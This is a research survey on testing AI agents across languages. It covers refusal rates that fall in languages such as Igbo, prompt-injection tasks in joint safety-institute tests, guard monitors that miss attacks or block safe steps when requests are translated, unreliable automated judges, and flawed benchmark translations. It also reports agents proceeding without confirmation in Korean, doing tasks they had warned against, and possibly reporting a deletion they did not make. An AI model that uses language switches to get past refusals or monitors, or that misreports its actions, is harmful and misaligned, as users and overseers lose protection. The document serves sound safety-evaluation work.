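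Across ten models, harmful requests led to a fetch 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% on average in six other languages. The next table shows the rates for the four proprietary models in English and five of those languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 77.4% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 60.0% | 79.3% | 57.8% |
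| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 43.9% | 39.9% | 44.7% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 70.3% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Fetching a page does no harm by itself, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave harmful answers more often after a fetch in Igbo (79.9%) than in English (44.4%). Multiplying these figures by the fetch rate in each language suggests that about 62% of the harmful requests got a harmful answer in Igbo, compared with about 9% in English.

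The four proprietary models fetched pages for harmful requests 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% of the time in Igbo. Their rate for harmless requests was about 95% in both languages, so they were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

Translating only the page did not consistently increase harm. Requiring an answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4% in the proprietary models, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. So in this experiment, refusal depended much more on the language of the request than on the language of the content.

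Nawal and colleagues also translated the system prompt and tool descriptions, which is the closest they came to localizing an interface. This raised the fetch rate for harmful requests by 5.8 to 12.1 points, depending on the language. A company that translates its agent's built-in instructions for a new market should therefore repeat its safety tests. However, none of the models was given a rendered screen, and all four proprietary models are now old.

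The smallest models became less harmful in some languages, but often because they couldn't do the task. When four small models had to write in Chinese or Hindi, an automated review classed only 40.0% of their harmless answers as real refusals and 51.5% as either unusable text or complaints about language difficulties. A more capable model could give harmful answers in many of the cases where these models failed.

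### The safety institutes' joint tests

In July 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes published its first joint test of agents, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the details. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu:

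- 93 tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud.
- 38 were harmless but led the agent to content with a planted instruction.
- 25 were harmless but ambiguous or risky, such as sending a file when two contacts have the same name.

The agents used simulated tools and saw no screens. Some tasks came from BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, but the organisers replaced its websites with tools. People who knew the language of each run marked it as a pass or a fail.

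The institutes didn't name the two models. Model A is a larger proprietary model, and Model B is a smaller one that anyone can download. These are the overall pass rates for English and five of the other languages:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.1% | 24.4% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 50.6% | 19.9% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Korean | 39.5% | 20.4% |

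Model A scored highest in English, but only its Korean score is clearly lower, because with 156 tasks and one run each, the margin of error on a difference is about 11 points. Model B matched or beat its English score only in French and Hindi, the two other languages in the table that its developer officially supports. The national teams' English scores for Model A ranged from 57.1% to 60%, so gaps of a few points mean very little.

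The overall pass rate also mixes safety with capability, because an agent passes a harmful task by refusing it but fails a harmless one if it refuses or can't use the tools. Seah and colleagues recommend looking at each type of task separately.

Model A resisted planted instructions in 66% of the English tasks, 61% of the Hindi, 58% of the Japanese and 79% of the Kiswahili. The agents often copied the planted text as ordinary data without acting on it. Both models also resisted better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and suspected that the models were less able to carry out the attacker's instructions. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

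The clearest drop in pass rate was in Korean. The Korean team compared 239 pairs of English and Korean runs, each pair on the same task. In 50 pairs only the English run passed, and in nine only the Korean run did. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split. The team noticed that the agents asked for clarification or confirmation more often in English, whereas in Korean they tended to go ahead with the task. The team didn't count these cases, so this is direct but only suggestive evidence that asking before acting can depend on the user's language.

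Singapore and South Korea followed this up with a study of data leaks by agents doing ordinary work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three agents 12 harmless tasks, including booking a flight in a browser and adding it to a shared calendar without exposing private details. The study focuses on how agents handle data rather than on differences between languages. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and which institute ran the test.

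Their scoring would be useful in a multilingual test. If an agent never sends an email, the question of whether the email leaked a password is scored "not applicable" instead of as a pass. In one set of runs, 19.1% of the safety questions for one agent were scored this way. Reporting that share for each language would show whether an agent avoided a risk or never reached it.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guide for outside evaluators and the network's plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

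### Two accidents that known software faults could cause

An agent can also do serious harm when the request is legitimate and no attacker is involved. The two examples below are predictions based on documented software behaviour, not recorded incidents involving agents.

The first is a permanent deletion. Suppose an agent is removing duplicate files on a computer set to Arabic and selects one file too many:

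1. A dialog asks whether to delete the files permanently. It is 440 pixels wide and starts at $x = 500$.
2. In the English version, Cancel is at $x = 620$ and Delete is at $x = 820$. Mirroring swaps them.
3. The agent notices the extra file and decides to cancel. It can't read the small Arabic labels reliably, so it relies on the layout it has seen most often and clicks at $x = 620$.
4. The click deletes the files, and the dialog closes.

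Pressing Cancel would also have closed the dialog, so the next screenshot may not show the mistake, and the agent could report that it had left the files alone. A shortened label could cause the same mistake in a layout that isn't mirrored, as with the two German buttons that both read "Konto …".

Pressing Escape would usually be safer than clicking. Reading the button's name from the accessibility tree would also help if the developer had labelled it correctly. LoWAgent's pop-ups lowered scores sharply even in English, so evaluators should test how an agent handles dialogs separately before adding the difficulty of translated labels.

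The second accident is a message that goes out half-written. A customer in Japan asks for a full refund, and a shop's agent wants to reply 全額を返金できるわけではありません, meaning that the shop can't necessarily refund the full amount. Japanese puts the negative at the end of the sentence:

1. The harness types the reply through an IME, one phrase at a time.
2. After 全額を返金できる, it presses Enter to confirm the characters.
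3. The chat program mistakes that Enter for a command to send.
4. The customer receives only the first part, which says that the shop can refund the full amount.

The agent now sees an empty text box. It might type the rest as a separate message, or assume its typing failed and start again. Either way, the customer has already read the promise. If the shop's owner had asked only for a draft, the agent would also have sent a message without permission, though by accident.

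Pasting the finished sentence would prevent this particular accident. Refusal training wouldn't help in either example, because the user's request was harmless and the agent was attempting the right action.

### Can an automated monitor follow a run in another language?

Many developers add a guard, a second model that checks each action and blocks those that look unsafe. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps from banking, travel, Slack and workplace tasks. They translated only the user's request, so the correct verdict stayed the same.

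The next table shows how translation changed four guards' results, in percentage points.

| Guard | Attacks caught, Turkish | Attacks caught, Amharic | Safe steps blocked, Turkish | Safe steps blocked, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −4.3 | −7.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +0.3 | +1.7 | +4.1 | +5.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | −3.1 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

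When requests were translated, only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks. Medium-sized guards more often blocked safe steps, which would annoy users and might lead them to switch the guard off. Some cases were far more extreme than the averages. After one request was translated into Turkish, TS-Guard, a purpose-built guard, blocked 92% of the task's steps instead of 12%. Rewording the English request had a smaller effect than translating it.

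The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is less reassuring than it looks, because its verdicts stayed the same when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request. The verdicts evidently depended on the rest of the record. A guard like this could catch an obvious attack in any request language, but it might miss a payment to the wrong supplier if the right name appeared only in the request.

Many of the changed verdicts came at steps where the agent's own notes repeated the original English request. The guards may have reacted to the mismatch between a Turkish request and English notes. This mismatch can also happen in real use, as Model B answered in English on about a quarter of the Korean and Kiswahili tasks in the joint tests. A run entirely in Turkish might cause fewer such errors, or different ones.

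The recorded steps were tool calls, which usually name the action and the recipient, but a computer-use agent's log may contain only a click at (620, 410) or the Enter key. To judge that step, a guard has to read the screenshot, which contains the same unfamiliar script and mirrored buttons that the agent has to interpret. In the refund example, a guard given only "press Enter to confirm the text" would have little reason to block it.

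### Automated judges and human reviewers

After a run, developers often ask another model to judge whether the agent behaved safely. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human reviewers. Model C is a large proprietary model, and Model D is a smaller one that officially supports only English. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the human reviewers in four of the languages.

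| Language | Model C, fraud | Model C, data leaks | Model D, fraud | Model D, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |

Model D's verdicts on Hindi data leaks were no more reliable than a coin toss, which would disagree with the human verdict about half the time. The model judges generally disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin, so evaluators can't apply the same correction in every language.

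A poor automated judge can reverse the measured gap between languages. On the 38 tasks with planted instructions, Japanese reviewers passed Model A on 25 in English and 22 in Japanese. Model C, the automated judge, passed it on only 10 in English and 11 in Japanese. The agent was slightly less safe in Japanese according to the reviewers, but slightly safer according to the judge. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain why the judge rejected most of the runs that the reviewers had passed.

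The choice of judge also matters for capability tests. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared six models as judges of coding agents on 55 tasks. GPT-4o scored highest in English, while Gemini scored highest in Arabic and Hindi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports an earlier exercise by the same network, recommends testing judges with prompts in different languages.

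The Canadian team found that records mixing right-to-left Farsi with left-to-right code were much more tiring for human reviewers to check, although software processed them without difficulty.

Judging an agent's safety only by its last message is risky in any language. The Korean team found runs in which the agent warned against a task and then did it anyway, and others in which it started a harmful action but ended with a refusal. If a company's safety staff translated only the final message into English, they would record the second kind of run as a success.

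The user is often the last person who can stop a harmful action, so they need to understand what the agent is asking. Model B's final output was in Hindi on only 71% of the Hindi tasks. If an agent asks in English whether it may send a payment, someone who reads only Hindi may approve it without knowing the amount or the recipient.

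## How can a real language gap be told from a badly translated test?

The automated judges in the safety institutes' joint tests were too lenient in some languages and too strict in others, so part of any measured gap between languages came from the judges. Translation can also distort a benchmark. An agent task's instruction, application data, tools and checker depend on one another, so if a translator changes one and leaves another alone, an agent can do everything right and still fail.

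### How a translation breaks a task

Sometimes a translated test uses two names for the same thing. One task in OmnilingualGAIA2 asks the agent to save the condos in a property app, but the Chinese version calls condos both 公寓 and 共管公寓. Caciolai and colleagues found that this made it impossible to filter for the right properties.

In other cases, the checker expects an English answer. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, give the example of a German chess task, which would go wrong like this:

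1. The English answer key contains Rd5, meaning that the rook moves to square d5.
2. The translator puts the question into German but leaves the key unchanged.
3. The agent finds the right move. The German word for rook is "Turm", so it answers Td5.
4. The checker ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, compares "td5" with "rd5" and marks the answer wrong.

The agent would have passed if it had ignored German notation. But translating every answer would cause other errors. The answer to another question is CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, which a machine translator turned into the Arabic word for a lion cub. A checker using that translation would reject the correct three-letter code.

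Translation can also change how hard a task is. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all three English runs of a task about events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles, and the model failed all nine runs of those versions. Some errors make a task easier, as when a machine translation of one German question came out in Italian and included the answer.

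Other differences are harder to classify. In one task, the user says "Delete my contact from the US" but has two US contacts. The English singular shows that the user expects only one, so Claude Opus 4.7 asked what to do. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages the model deleted both contacts. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation defect. But a Japanese user could easily write the same sentence, so users still risk losing a contact, even if the comparison with English is unfair.

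Model judges can create a gap between languages even when the agent behaves identically. Caciolai and colleagues took 153 recorded runs whose result depended on their judge and translated them into ten languages. The judge passed 66.7% of the runs in English but 62.1% of the same runs in Hindi, a difference of seven runs. In a separate Spanish run, the judge rejected an email for misspelling a name as "Dupon", although the agent had written "Dupont".

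### How BabelFlow translates a benchmark

BabelArena, by Kuang and colleagues, has 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including ordering food, planning trips, shopping and customer service. Each task is in 23 languages. The agents call software tools, so BabelArena doesn't test whether they can read a screen or use a mouse and keyboard. Its translation method, BabelFlow, would still be useful for a computer-use benchmark.

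An AI coding agent first runs the original benchmark and lists every piece of text it uses, noting which pieces have to match. It then gives each piece one of three types:

| Translation type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Preserve | Tool names, IDs, codes and dates, along with source documents and images |
| Translate freely | Instructions, descriptions and scoring guidelines |
| Translate once and reuse | Cities, products, weekdays and any terms the checker looks for |

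Another model translates the text, and the workflow puts it back in its original position. Three models then run the original and translated versions side by side and independently check four layers:

1. **Structure:** all the files are present and have the same structure as before.
2. **Consistency:** names match across the task, data, tools and checker, and protected values haven't changed.
3. **Meaning:** the translation keeps the intent and every constraint.
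4. **Behaviour:** equivalent actions produce the same results and grades in both versions.

The behaviour check could catch the chess error. If a tester submits the right move in each language's notation and only the English version passes, the fault must be in the test. Human reviewers examine everything the models flag, discard false alarms and send real errors back for correction. This process repeats until no errors remain, and then a reviewer tries a random sample of tasks.

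Kuang and colleagues compared three methods on 40 tasks translated into Chinese. A broken reference is a name that differs between parts of a task or doesn't refer to anything.

| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks that behave differently | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each text separately | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Also reuse translations of shared names | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
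| Full BabelFlow | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.35 |

Reusing translations brought most of the improvement, cutting the number of tasks with broken references from eight to three. Adding the checks and human corrections reduced it to one but used almost twice as many tokens. A difference of two tasks could be chance, but the extra checks might find more errors in Lao or Burmese, because Chinese is one of the easier languages for a model to translate into. The checks also need to be run only once, while a broken task affects every later score.

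### BabelArena's results in 23 languages

Five models attempted every task three times. The table shows their average success rate on a single attempt in each group of languages.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | High to low, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | −6.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | −6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | −9.5 |
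| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | −8.5 |

The high-resource group includes Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish as well as English, so these drops don't measure the gap between English and other languages. The low-resource group consists of Belarusian, Eastern Punjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Telugu.

Translation quality could explain part of the decline, because poorer translations would produce the same pattern as weaker agents. On a five-point quality scale, translations averaged 4.28 for the high-resource languages, 4.02 for the medium-resource ones and 3.91 for the low-resource ones. Human experts graded the first group and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the other two, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. VitaBench, one of the four source benchmarks, was written in Chinese, so its English tasks are translations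 too.

Kuang and colleagues also had a model classify 1,600 failed VitaBench runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Problems with the final answer were the most common in every language, but tool errors and unproductive loops made up a larger share in Thai and Tamil. In Tamil, agents sometimes gave a tool a value in the wrong language.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can understand the request and choose the right tool, yet fail because the tool accepts only English values. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) calls this "argument language mismatch" and argues that standard measures of tool use miss it. If the real service has that restriction, the agent needs to learn to work with it. But if a translator changed the names the agent sees without changing the ones the tool accepts, the benchmark is at fault.

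Tasks in low-resource languages also cost more to run because they use more tokens. On VitaBench, Claude Opus 4.8 used 2.06 times as many input tokens as on the same tasks in English, and the other models used 1.69 to 1.92 times as many. Claude took only 5% more turns, so extra steps explain little of its increase. The fixed instructions and tool descriptions took up 2.20 times as many tokens, probably because the model splits less familiar scripts into smaller pieces.

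Shopping tasks did require more steps. The simulated shop ranks products by how many words they share with the search. In low-resource languages, between 54% and 69% of searches returned nothing, compared with 6% to 17% in English. Qwen 3.8 Max began one Telugu task with English search terms and made 158 searches. In English, it found the same four products with five searches. A real shop might recognise English terms or different spellings, so some of the extra steps may come from the simulation.

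A successful run could still leave the user with text in the wrong language. Qwen 3.8 Max kept to the right language in 94.5% of runs in high-resource languages but only 81.7% of runs in low-resource ones. In a sample of wrong-language runs from two of the source benchmarks, 91.2% of the switches were to English.

### How much of the gap disappears after repairs?

*GAIA-v2-LILT* gives the most direct answer. It used automatic checks and bilingual linguists to review 165 research questions that MAPS had machine-translated into five languages. The linguists edited between 81% and 100% of the questions, depending on the language. The next table shows scores averaged across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their average in English was 73.3%.

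| Language | Score before repairs | Score after repairs | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.9% | 49.5% | −40.4 | −23.8 |
| German | 48.9% | 65.7% | −24.4 | −7.7 |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 62.0% | −39.2 | −11.3 |
| Korean | 33.7% | 62.0% | −39.6 | −11.3 |
| Portuguese | 48.3% | 62.2% | −25.0 | −11.1 |

The average gap fell by roughly 60%, from about 34 points to 13. MAPS measured its reported fall in GAIA accuracy on the unrepaired translations, so that figure probably overstates how much worse its agents were outside English.

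The remaining 13 points can't all be attributed to the agents. Some information is harder to find on the web in Korean or Arabic, and attached files stayed in English. The reviewers also adapted some content. For example, a question about returning bottles on a US road trip became one about Korean routes and a Korean recycling scheme. Kim and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same, but they didn't check this by running agents during the review. They also work for LILT, which sells this kind of service.

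Their results suggest that a small budget is best spent first on fixing mismatches between questions and answers. After reviewers fixed such a mismatch, Gemini's result changed 67.9% of the time, compared with 40.6% after they fixed awkward wording. Many questions had several faults, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each repair.

In OmnilingualGAIA2, Caciolai and colleagues instead left the translations as they were and estimated why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. An AI agent compared failed runs with successful English runs of the same task, and the team adjusted the results to represent Claude's whole 14-point gap on single attempts. They attributed 55.4% of the gap to Claude, 34.5% to translation and 10.1% to the checker. On that basis, roughly eight points would remain if the translations and checker were perfect. Human annotators rechecked 140 of the classifications and agreed with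 91.4% of them.

The share of failures caused by translation depends heavily on which failures researchers examine. On tasks that Claude never completed in the other language, translation caused 59% of the failures. On tasks it completed in some runs but not others, translation caused 12% and the agent 75%. Looking only at tasks it never completed would therefore exaggerate the role of translation. The difference also suggests checking the translation first when an agent always passes a task in English but never in Turkish.

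The share of failures attributed to the agent may still be too high. The checker fails a run if the agent makes more changes than expected, even if it corrects a mistake and finishes with the right result, and Caciolai and colleagues classify these runs as agent failures. Translation quality also affects scores on its own, as two agents each scored about four points lower when a weaker translator translated the same tasks.

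Faults in the test therefore accounted for about 45% of the measured gap in one study and 60% in the other. A gap measured on an uncorrected machine-translated test could easily be twice as large as the real one.

### Control or realism?

Chen and colleagues used matched screenshots to keep differences in layout and task steps out of MPR-GUI-Bench. But some of those differences, such as the mirrored layout in Arabic, come from the language itself. Others come from the particular app, such as an advertisement that appears in one Chinese app but might not appear in another. Removing the advertisement is reasonable when measuring the effect of language, but removing the mirrored layout changes what the experiment measures.

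*J-tau* (2026), a fully localized Japanese test of agents that talk to users and call tools, puts more weight on realism. It gives examples of agents failing on a translated benchmark because the tools accept values in another language, or because the people and places don't fit the cultural setting. A realistic test can still keep its tools in English, as many real applications do, and *J-tau* found that English tool definitions did little harm to sufficiently capable models.

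A developer deciding whether to improve a model's Japanese needs tasks matched across languages, while a company in Osaka needs results from the software its staff use. *LoWAgent* is a compromise between the two because it uses matched tasks on working websites.

### Crossing the instruction and interface languages

A crossed design runs the same tasks with every combination of instruction and interface language. It can separate the effects of the two, which most multilingual benchmarks change together. The success rates below are invented.

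| | English interface | Interface in language X |
|---|---|---|
| **English instruction** | 85% | 78% |
| **Instruction in language X** | 82% | 80% |

A benchmark that changes the instruction and interface languages together would show only the fall from 85% to 80%. In the full table, the agent's score falls by three points when only the instruction language changes and by seven when only the interface language changes. Changing both lowers the score by five points, rather than the ten expected if the two effects added up.

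The difference is called an interaction. If the first letter is the instruction language, the second is the interface language and E stands for English, it is

$$I = (S_{XX} - S_{EX}) - (S_{XE} - S_{EE})$$

which here gives $(80 - 78) - (82 - 85) = 5$ points. Switching the instruction to language X hurts on an English screen but helps on a screen in language X. The VenusBench-GD results suggested a similar benefit when Chinese instructions matched Chinese screens. In that case, translating a user's request into English could make the agent worse at finding the right button.

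No benchmark described so far fills all four cells with live screen-based tasks. WindowsWorld, by Li and colleagues, covers one column, and *LoWAgent* covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

The closest design is *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in Southeast Asian languages. It starts with everything in English, then switches the language of only the conversation, only the tool descriptions, or the whole environment. But the last condition also translates the policies and database, so the design isn't a clean two-by-two comparison. The test also uses a simulated user, whose behaviour can change with the language.

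*LoWAgent* could fill the missing cells with fairly little extra work by giving agents English instructions for its Urdu sites and Urdu instructions for its English ones. If an English instruction gives a product's English name and the site lists only the Urdu one, the agent also has to translate the name. Writing product names in the instructions as they appear on the site would keep that extra difficulty out of the comparison.

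### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 85% in English and 80% in another language. A study with 80% power would detect this difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. If the two scores come from separate sets of tasks, the number needed in each language is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2875}{0.0025} \approx 900$$

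Using the same tasks in both languages can reduce this number, because only the tasks whose outcome changes affect the gap. If they make up a share $d$ of the total and $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If 15% of tasks change outcome between languages, this gives about 470 tasks. The agent would pass about 47 of them only in English and 24 only in the other language. McNemar's test, which Caciolai and colleagues used, checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would normally produce.

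Pairing saves more tasks when the agent's outcome changes less often between languages. In OmnilingualGAIA2, Claude Opus 4.7's outcome changed in about 19% of the 6,056 pairs, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At that rate, a study would need about 590 tasks. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the outcome would change in 29% of pairs and pairing would save no tasks.

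Ordinary variation between runs can also hide an effect of language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the sequences of tools an agent calls in repeated runs, both within one language and between languages. When the models' output was made more random, runs in the same language became much less alike, while agreement between languages hardly changed, so the gap between the two narrowed. With the randomness turned off, runs in the same language were more alike than runs in different languages in all 24 comparisons.

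Repeating each task reduces this noise, but three runs of 300 tasks are not equivalent to 900 different tasks, because the 300 could still be unusually easy or hard in one language.

A larger sample also can't correct a bad translation. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that translation errors made 6.4% of their task-language pairs unsolvable. If such errors affected easy and hard tasks equally, an agent with a true success rate of 85% in both languages would score 79.6% on the translated test. That drop is close to the five-point drop in the sample-size example, and running 900 tasks would make the false result look more certain.

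## How should an agent be tested before it is used in another locale?

Even a carefully translated benchmark covers only one language at a time, and tests that take less work can find many of the faults that would stop an agent. Software companies have long run such tests first when preparing a program for other countries. Microsoft recommends reviewing the code and the English text, then testing a pseudo-localized version, and only then translating into one or two pilot languages. Much of this also applies to agents, although a test that finds faults in software may show much less about an agent using it.

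### Artificial translations

Pseudo-localization replaces interface text with artificial text that English speakers can still read. "Save file" might become "[Šåvé fîlé one]". If a label has no accents, developers forgot to make it translatable, and a missing bracket shows that the program has cut the label off. Microsoft suggests making English text 40% longer to imitate real translations.

The next table lists test settings from Microsoft, Mozilla, Android Developers' *Test your app with pseudolocales* and Apple's *Testing Your Internationalized App*.

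| System | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Base, mirrored and East Asian pseudo-locales | Unusual formats for dates, times and numbers |
| Android | English (XA) | Accents, extra length and brackets |
| Android | AR (XB) | Right-to-left text with the letters in reverse order |
| Firefox | Accented | Accents, about 30% extra length and brackets |
| Firefox | Bidi | Upside-down letters in a right-to-left interface |
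| Apple's Xcode | Double-length | Every label appears twice |
| Apple's Xcode | Right-to-left | Right-to-left writing direction |

An agent that passes a task in English but fails it with accented labels may depend on exact English wording. For example, an agent that searches the accessibility tree for a button named "Save" won't find "[Šåvé one]". An agent that uses screenshots might instead have trouble reading the accents. Running the agent with and without the tree would help separate the two causes.

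Passing the test is weak evidence that an agent can work in any real language. In French, for example, the "Save" button is labelled "Enregistrer", which an agent can't work out from the letters of "Save".

Pseudo-localization can also test the checker before anyone pays for a translation. If a person completes the task correctly with the accented labels and the checker rejects the result, the checker probably depends on English text. OSWorld's check for a tab named "About Profiles" might fail this way.

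A mirrored page with ordinary English words tests right-to-left layout better than a pseudolocale that also alters the text. Android's right-to-left pseudolocale turns "pseudolocales rule!" into "!elur selacoloduesp". Firefox's turns letters upside down, and Mozilla received feedback that people found them too difficult to read. An agent that fails on these screens may just be bad at reading backwards or upside-down English, which using an Arabic interface doesn't require.

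Android's pseudo-locales also work only in apps whose developers have enabled them, usually in test builds, so an outside evaluator can't use them with most commercial apps.

### Finding broken layouts automatically

An agent can understand a German menu and still fail because a long label covers the next button. A layout check before the run would show whether the software caused the failure.

*Effective Automated Repair of Internationalization Presentation Failures in Web Applications* (Mahajan, Alameer and colleagues, 2021) describes GWALI, a program that compares a page with its translation. It records where each element is relative to the others, such as one link to the right of another, and reports relative positions that differ in the translation. On 54 real pages, 91% of the failures it reported were genuine and it missed none. It took about ten seconds per page.

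Mahajan and colleagues describe a Twitter help page in Russian where the longer text pushed the last menu link onto a second line, blocking the submenu of the first link. An agent could read every word and still be unable to use the submenu. They cite an earlier study that found layout failures on more than 75% of internationalized pages, so an evaluator who uses real translated sites should expect some.

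The same team built a repair program that fixed 94% of the failures detected on 46 pages. Testing an agent before and after such a repair would show how much the broken layout lowers its score.

GWALI's method suits translations that keep the original layout. On a correctly mirrored Arabic page, almost every left-right relationship changes. Yadav (2026), in *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects*, takes a different approach:

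1. A browser draws the same page twice, once from left to right and once from right to left.
2. The detector measures how far each block is from the left edge of its container in the first version and from the right edge in the second.
3. It reports a fault if the distances differ by more than two pixels.
4. A separate check looks for Arabic or Hebrew text with left alignment or a border only on the left.

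Yadav reconstructed 14 real bugs from old fixes to two web design toolkits. Together, the checks found 13 of them and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. Yadav treats this result as an upper bound because real pages are more complicated than the reconstructions. The detector found one of the two bugs that were tested in their original code.

A simpler method mirrors the left-to-right screenshot and compares it with the right-to-left one. It reached an F1 score of 0.87, even with a threshold tuned on the same 14 bugs. F1 combines the share of bugs a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

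Pseudo-localization found none of the 14 bugs and raised two false alarms. But Yadav's version automatically checked only for text that overflowed its container. A person looking at a right-to-left test screen could still notice a button on the wrong side.

If one of these detectors finds no layout fault, such a fault is less likely to explain an agent's failure. The agent may still be unable to use the page, and the detectors aren't designed to find mistranslations or changed keyboard shortcuts.

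### Native speakers and the choice of languages

Microsoft's *Localization testing* recommends that native speakers review translations in the running program, alongside a colleague who knows how it works. The reviewers can catch faults that testing with artificial text (pseudo-localization) misses, such as a translation longer than that text, stacked accents with the tops cut off, or a Chinese list that can't be sorted by number of strokes. Where a full review costs too much, Microsoft suggests reviewing a sample.

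For an agent test, reviewers also need to read the instructions and the answers that the checker accepts. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests for language models, annotators marked only 20% of the items in one machine-translated benchmark as sound. Machine translation did much better in *SEATauBench*, where native speakers found four major errors in 1,004 reviewed pieces of text across five languages. The two teams used different error categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why it is worth checking a sample of a translation before using it.

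Microsoft chooses pilot languages that are likely to expose faults. German has long words and a different sentence structure, Arabic and Hebrew need mirrored layouts, and Chinese and Japanese use thousands of characters. Arabic and Japanese would be a good first pair for an agent because Arabic tests mirroring and Japanese tests IMEs. The choice should also depend on the agent's job. An agent that pays invoices in Germany needs a German test even though the alphabet is familiar, because missing a decimal comma could turn a payment of €49.90, written 49,90 in German, into one of €4,990.

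Bilal and Mughal (2026), in *All Green, Still Broken*, show how easily developers can overlook a second market. Their rental-search website passed all 1,553 automated tests before each release, but six defects still reached users. Two came from assumptions about the first country the site served. In one, the site failed to save a search because a rule from that country rejected a value that was valid in the second. The developers had always tested with an account in the first country.

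An automatic search of the developers' descriptions of 252 bug fixes classed 23 as problems with the second market. That count is approximate and comes from a single product. The developers' main remedy, which takes little effort, is now to go through every market-specific screen as a user in the second country. An agent developer could start similarly by watching the agent complete one ordinary task in each new market.

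### Can agents find localization faults?

An agent that explored an app in every language and reported what looked wrong could save a lot of work. Published results aren't encouraging, but they cover display faults and software defects in general, and stronger models may do better.

*UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,759 Chinese-language pages. The average F1 score was 0.20 for overflowing text, 0.31 for overlapping containers and 0.11 for inconsistent text across a series of screens. *GUITester* (2026) tests how well agents find bugs. The phone agent Mobile-Agent-V3 found none of the defects in one of its two types of task and 1.2% in the other.

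These results also matter for ordinary tasks, because a model that doesn't detect overflowing text may also click a label without detecting that part of it is missing.

Automating only the exploration has worked better. In *Detecting Localization and Internationalization Failures in Android Apps*, Felipe (2025) used DroidBot, a program with no language model, to explore 50 apps in up to seven locales and take screenshots. A person then found 41 failures in the screenshots, most often missing translations. The app developers accepted about 80% of them. The exploration took 711 machine hours, or three hours for each app in each locale.

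An AI agent might reach screens that DroidBot can't, such as those behind a form that needs sensible answers. But it would need instructions to report faults, because an agent trained to finish tasks may work around an untranslated button without mentioning it.

### Check the typing first

The first test should check text entry, which doesn't require the model. The harness enters a fixed list of strings, and a program compares what the application stored with what the harness sent. This test should come first because a harness that drops accents would lower the results of every later test.

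Aggarwal and colleagues' input tests are a good starting point, but an evaluator should repeat them with each keyboard layout and with the IME on and off. Useful additions include:

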